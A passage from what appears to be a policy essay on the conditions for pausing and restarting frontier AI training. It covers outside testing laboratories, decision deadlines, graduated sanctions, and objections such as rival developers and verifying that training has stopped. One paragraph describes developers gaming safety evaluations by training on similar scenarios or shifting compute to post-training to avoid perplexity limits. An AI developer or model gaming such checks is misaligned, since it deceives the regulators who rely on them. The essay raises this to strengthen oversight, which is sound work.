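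The timing of the laboratory's work matters as much as its independence. The outside review of OpenAI's monitors came too early to test the remedies, and the Garante tested Replika's age checks too late to affect the service's return. The laboratory publishes its own findings so that the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's account, as it had to with CAISI's findings on Fable 5.

The condition names a decision-maker with a duty to act, whereas Microsoft waited for Congress, which had no such duty. New York named an official for its school moratorium but gave her no deadline, so the draft adds deadlines and lets the developer go to court. The pause continues in the meantime so that it can't lapse through inaction, as California's body camera ban did.

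The limit on new requirements is a response to the US order on Fable 5, which ended with commitments that went well beyond the reported flaw. Some of those commitments may have been sensible, but a developer that expects more requirements to be added has less reason to meet the existing ones.

A reimposed pause would first apply to a single run, because the threat of a small sanction is more credible than the threat of a second full stop. Italy's Garante never imposed a second full stop on ChatGPT. The condition that keeps internet access off follows the example of Brazil, which only partially lifted its suspension of Meta.

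### Objections

Developers will try to pass the test rather than remove the danger. Secret scenarios and an outside laboratory make this harder, but they can't prevent it, because a developer could train its model on thousands of similar scenarios. A developer close to a perplexity limit could stop pretraining and put its money into later training, which can make a model much more capable without changing the score. Using several different kinds of measures, including direct tests of what the finished system can do, would partly address these problems.

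The right criteria may also be impossible to know in advance. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Amodei wrote in June that regulators often lack the information they need for complicated decisions.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, answers that waiting for mature knowledge could take decades. He recommends publishing rough criteria early and revising them as problems appear, much as companies do with products. This argument is persuasive for harms that people can notice and repair, but weaker for irreversible harms, because the first criteria might fail before anyone could revise them.

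People who oppose frontier AI altogether might try to prolong a pause indefinitely by demanding proof that no test can provide. The 60-day reviews would expose this, because the agency would have to publish what was still missing. But some critics openly want a permanent stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. A legislature that wants a permanent stop should pass a ban, because an impossible condition hides the decision from voters and leaves a developer spending money on a test it can't pass.

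The hardest objection is that rivals may not stop. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Anthropic's position in June was that it would support a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026).

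Governments have not been keen either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

The decision rule can include the risk from rivals. In the invented example, suppose that each month of waiting raises by one percentage point the chance that a careless rival causes the €5 billion of damage. This adds €50 million to the cost of waiting, bringing it to €90 million. The month's work reduces the expected harm by only €75 million, so the developer should restart. If the rival stops under the same condition, the cost falls back to €40 million and waiting is worthwhile again. The objection is therefore a good argument for sharing conditions rather than having none.

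The length of the pause also matters. According to ABC News, Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if a 90-day wait stopped all progress, which Amodei's would not, it would use up a quarter to half of that lead.

Finally, product suspensions may be a poor guide to pausing training, where a serious accident could happen before there is any product to test or withdraw. The number of days ChatGPT or Grok was offline is therefore little help in deciding how long a frontier pause should last. The institutional problems still apply, because an official can accept an unverified letter about a training run as easily as one about a chatbot.

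Proving that anything has stopped is harder for a training pause than it was in most of the product cases. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining its next model or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic did, however, mention the delay in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Evaluators who work inside the companies could check such dates directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them, but thezvi reports that neither company gives them full employee access, partly to protect its trade secrets. An agency that ordered a pause would need at least enough access to see which training runs were using the developer's computers.
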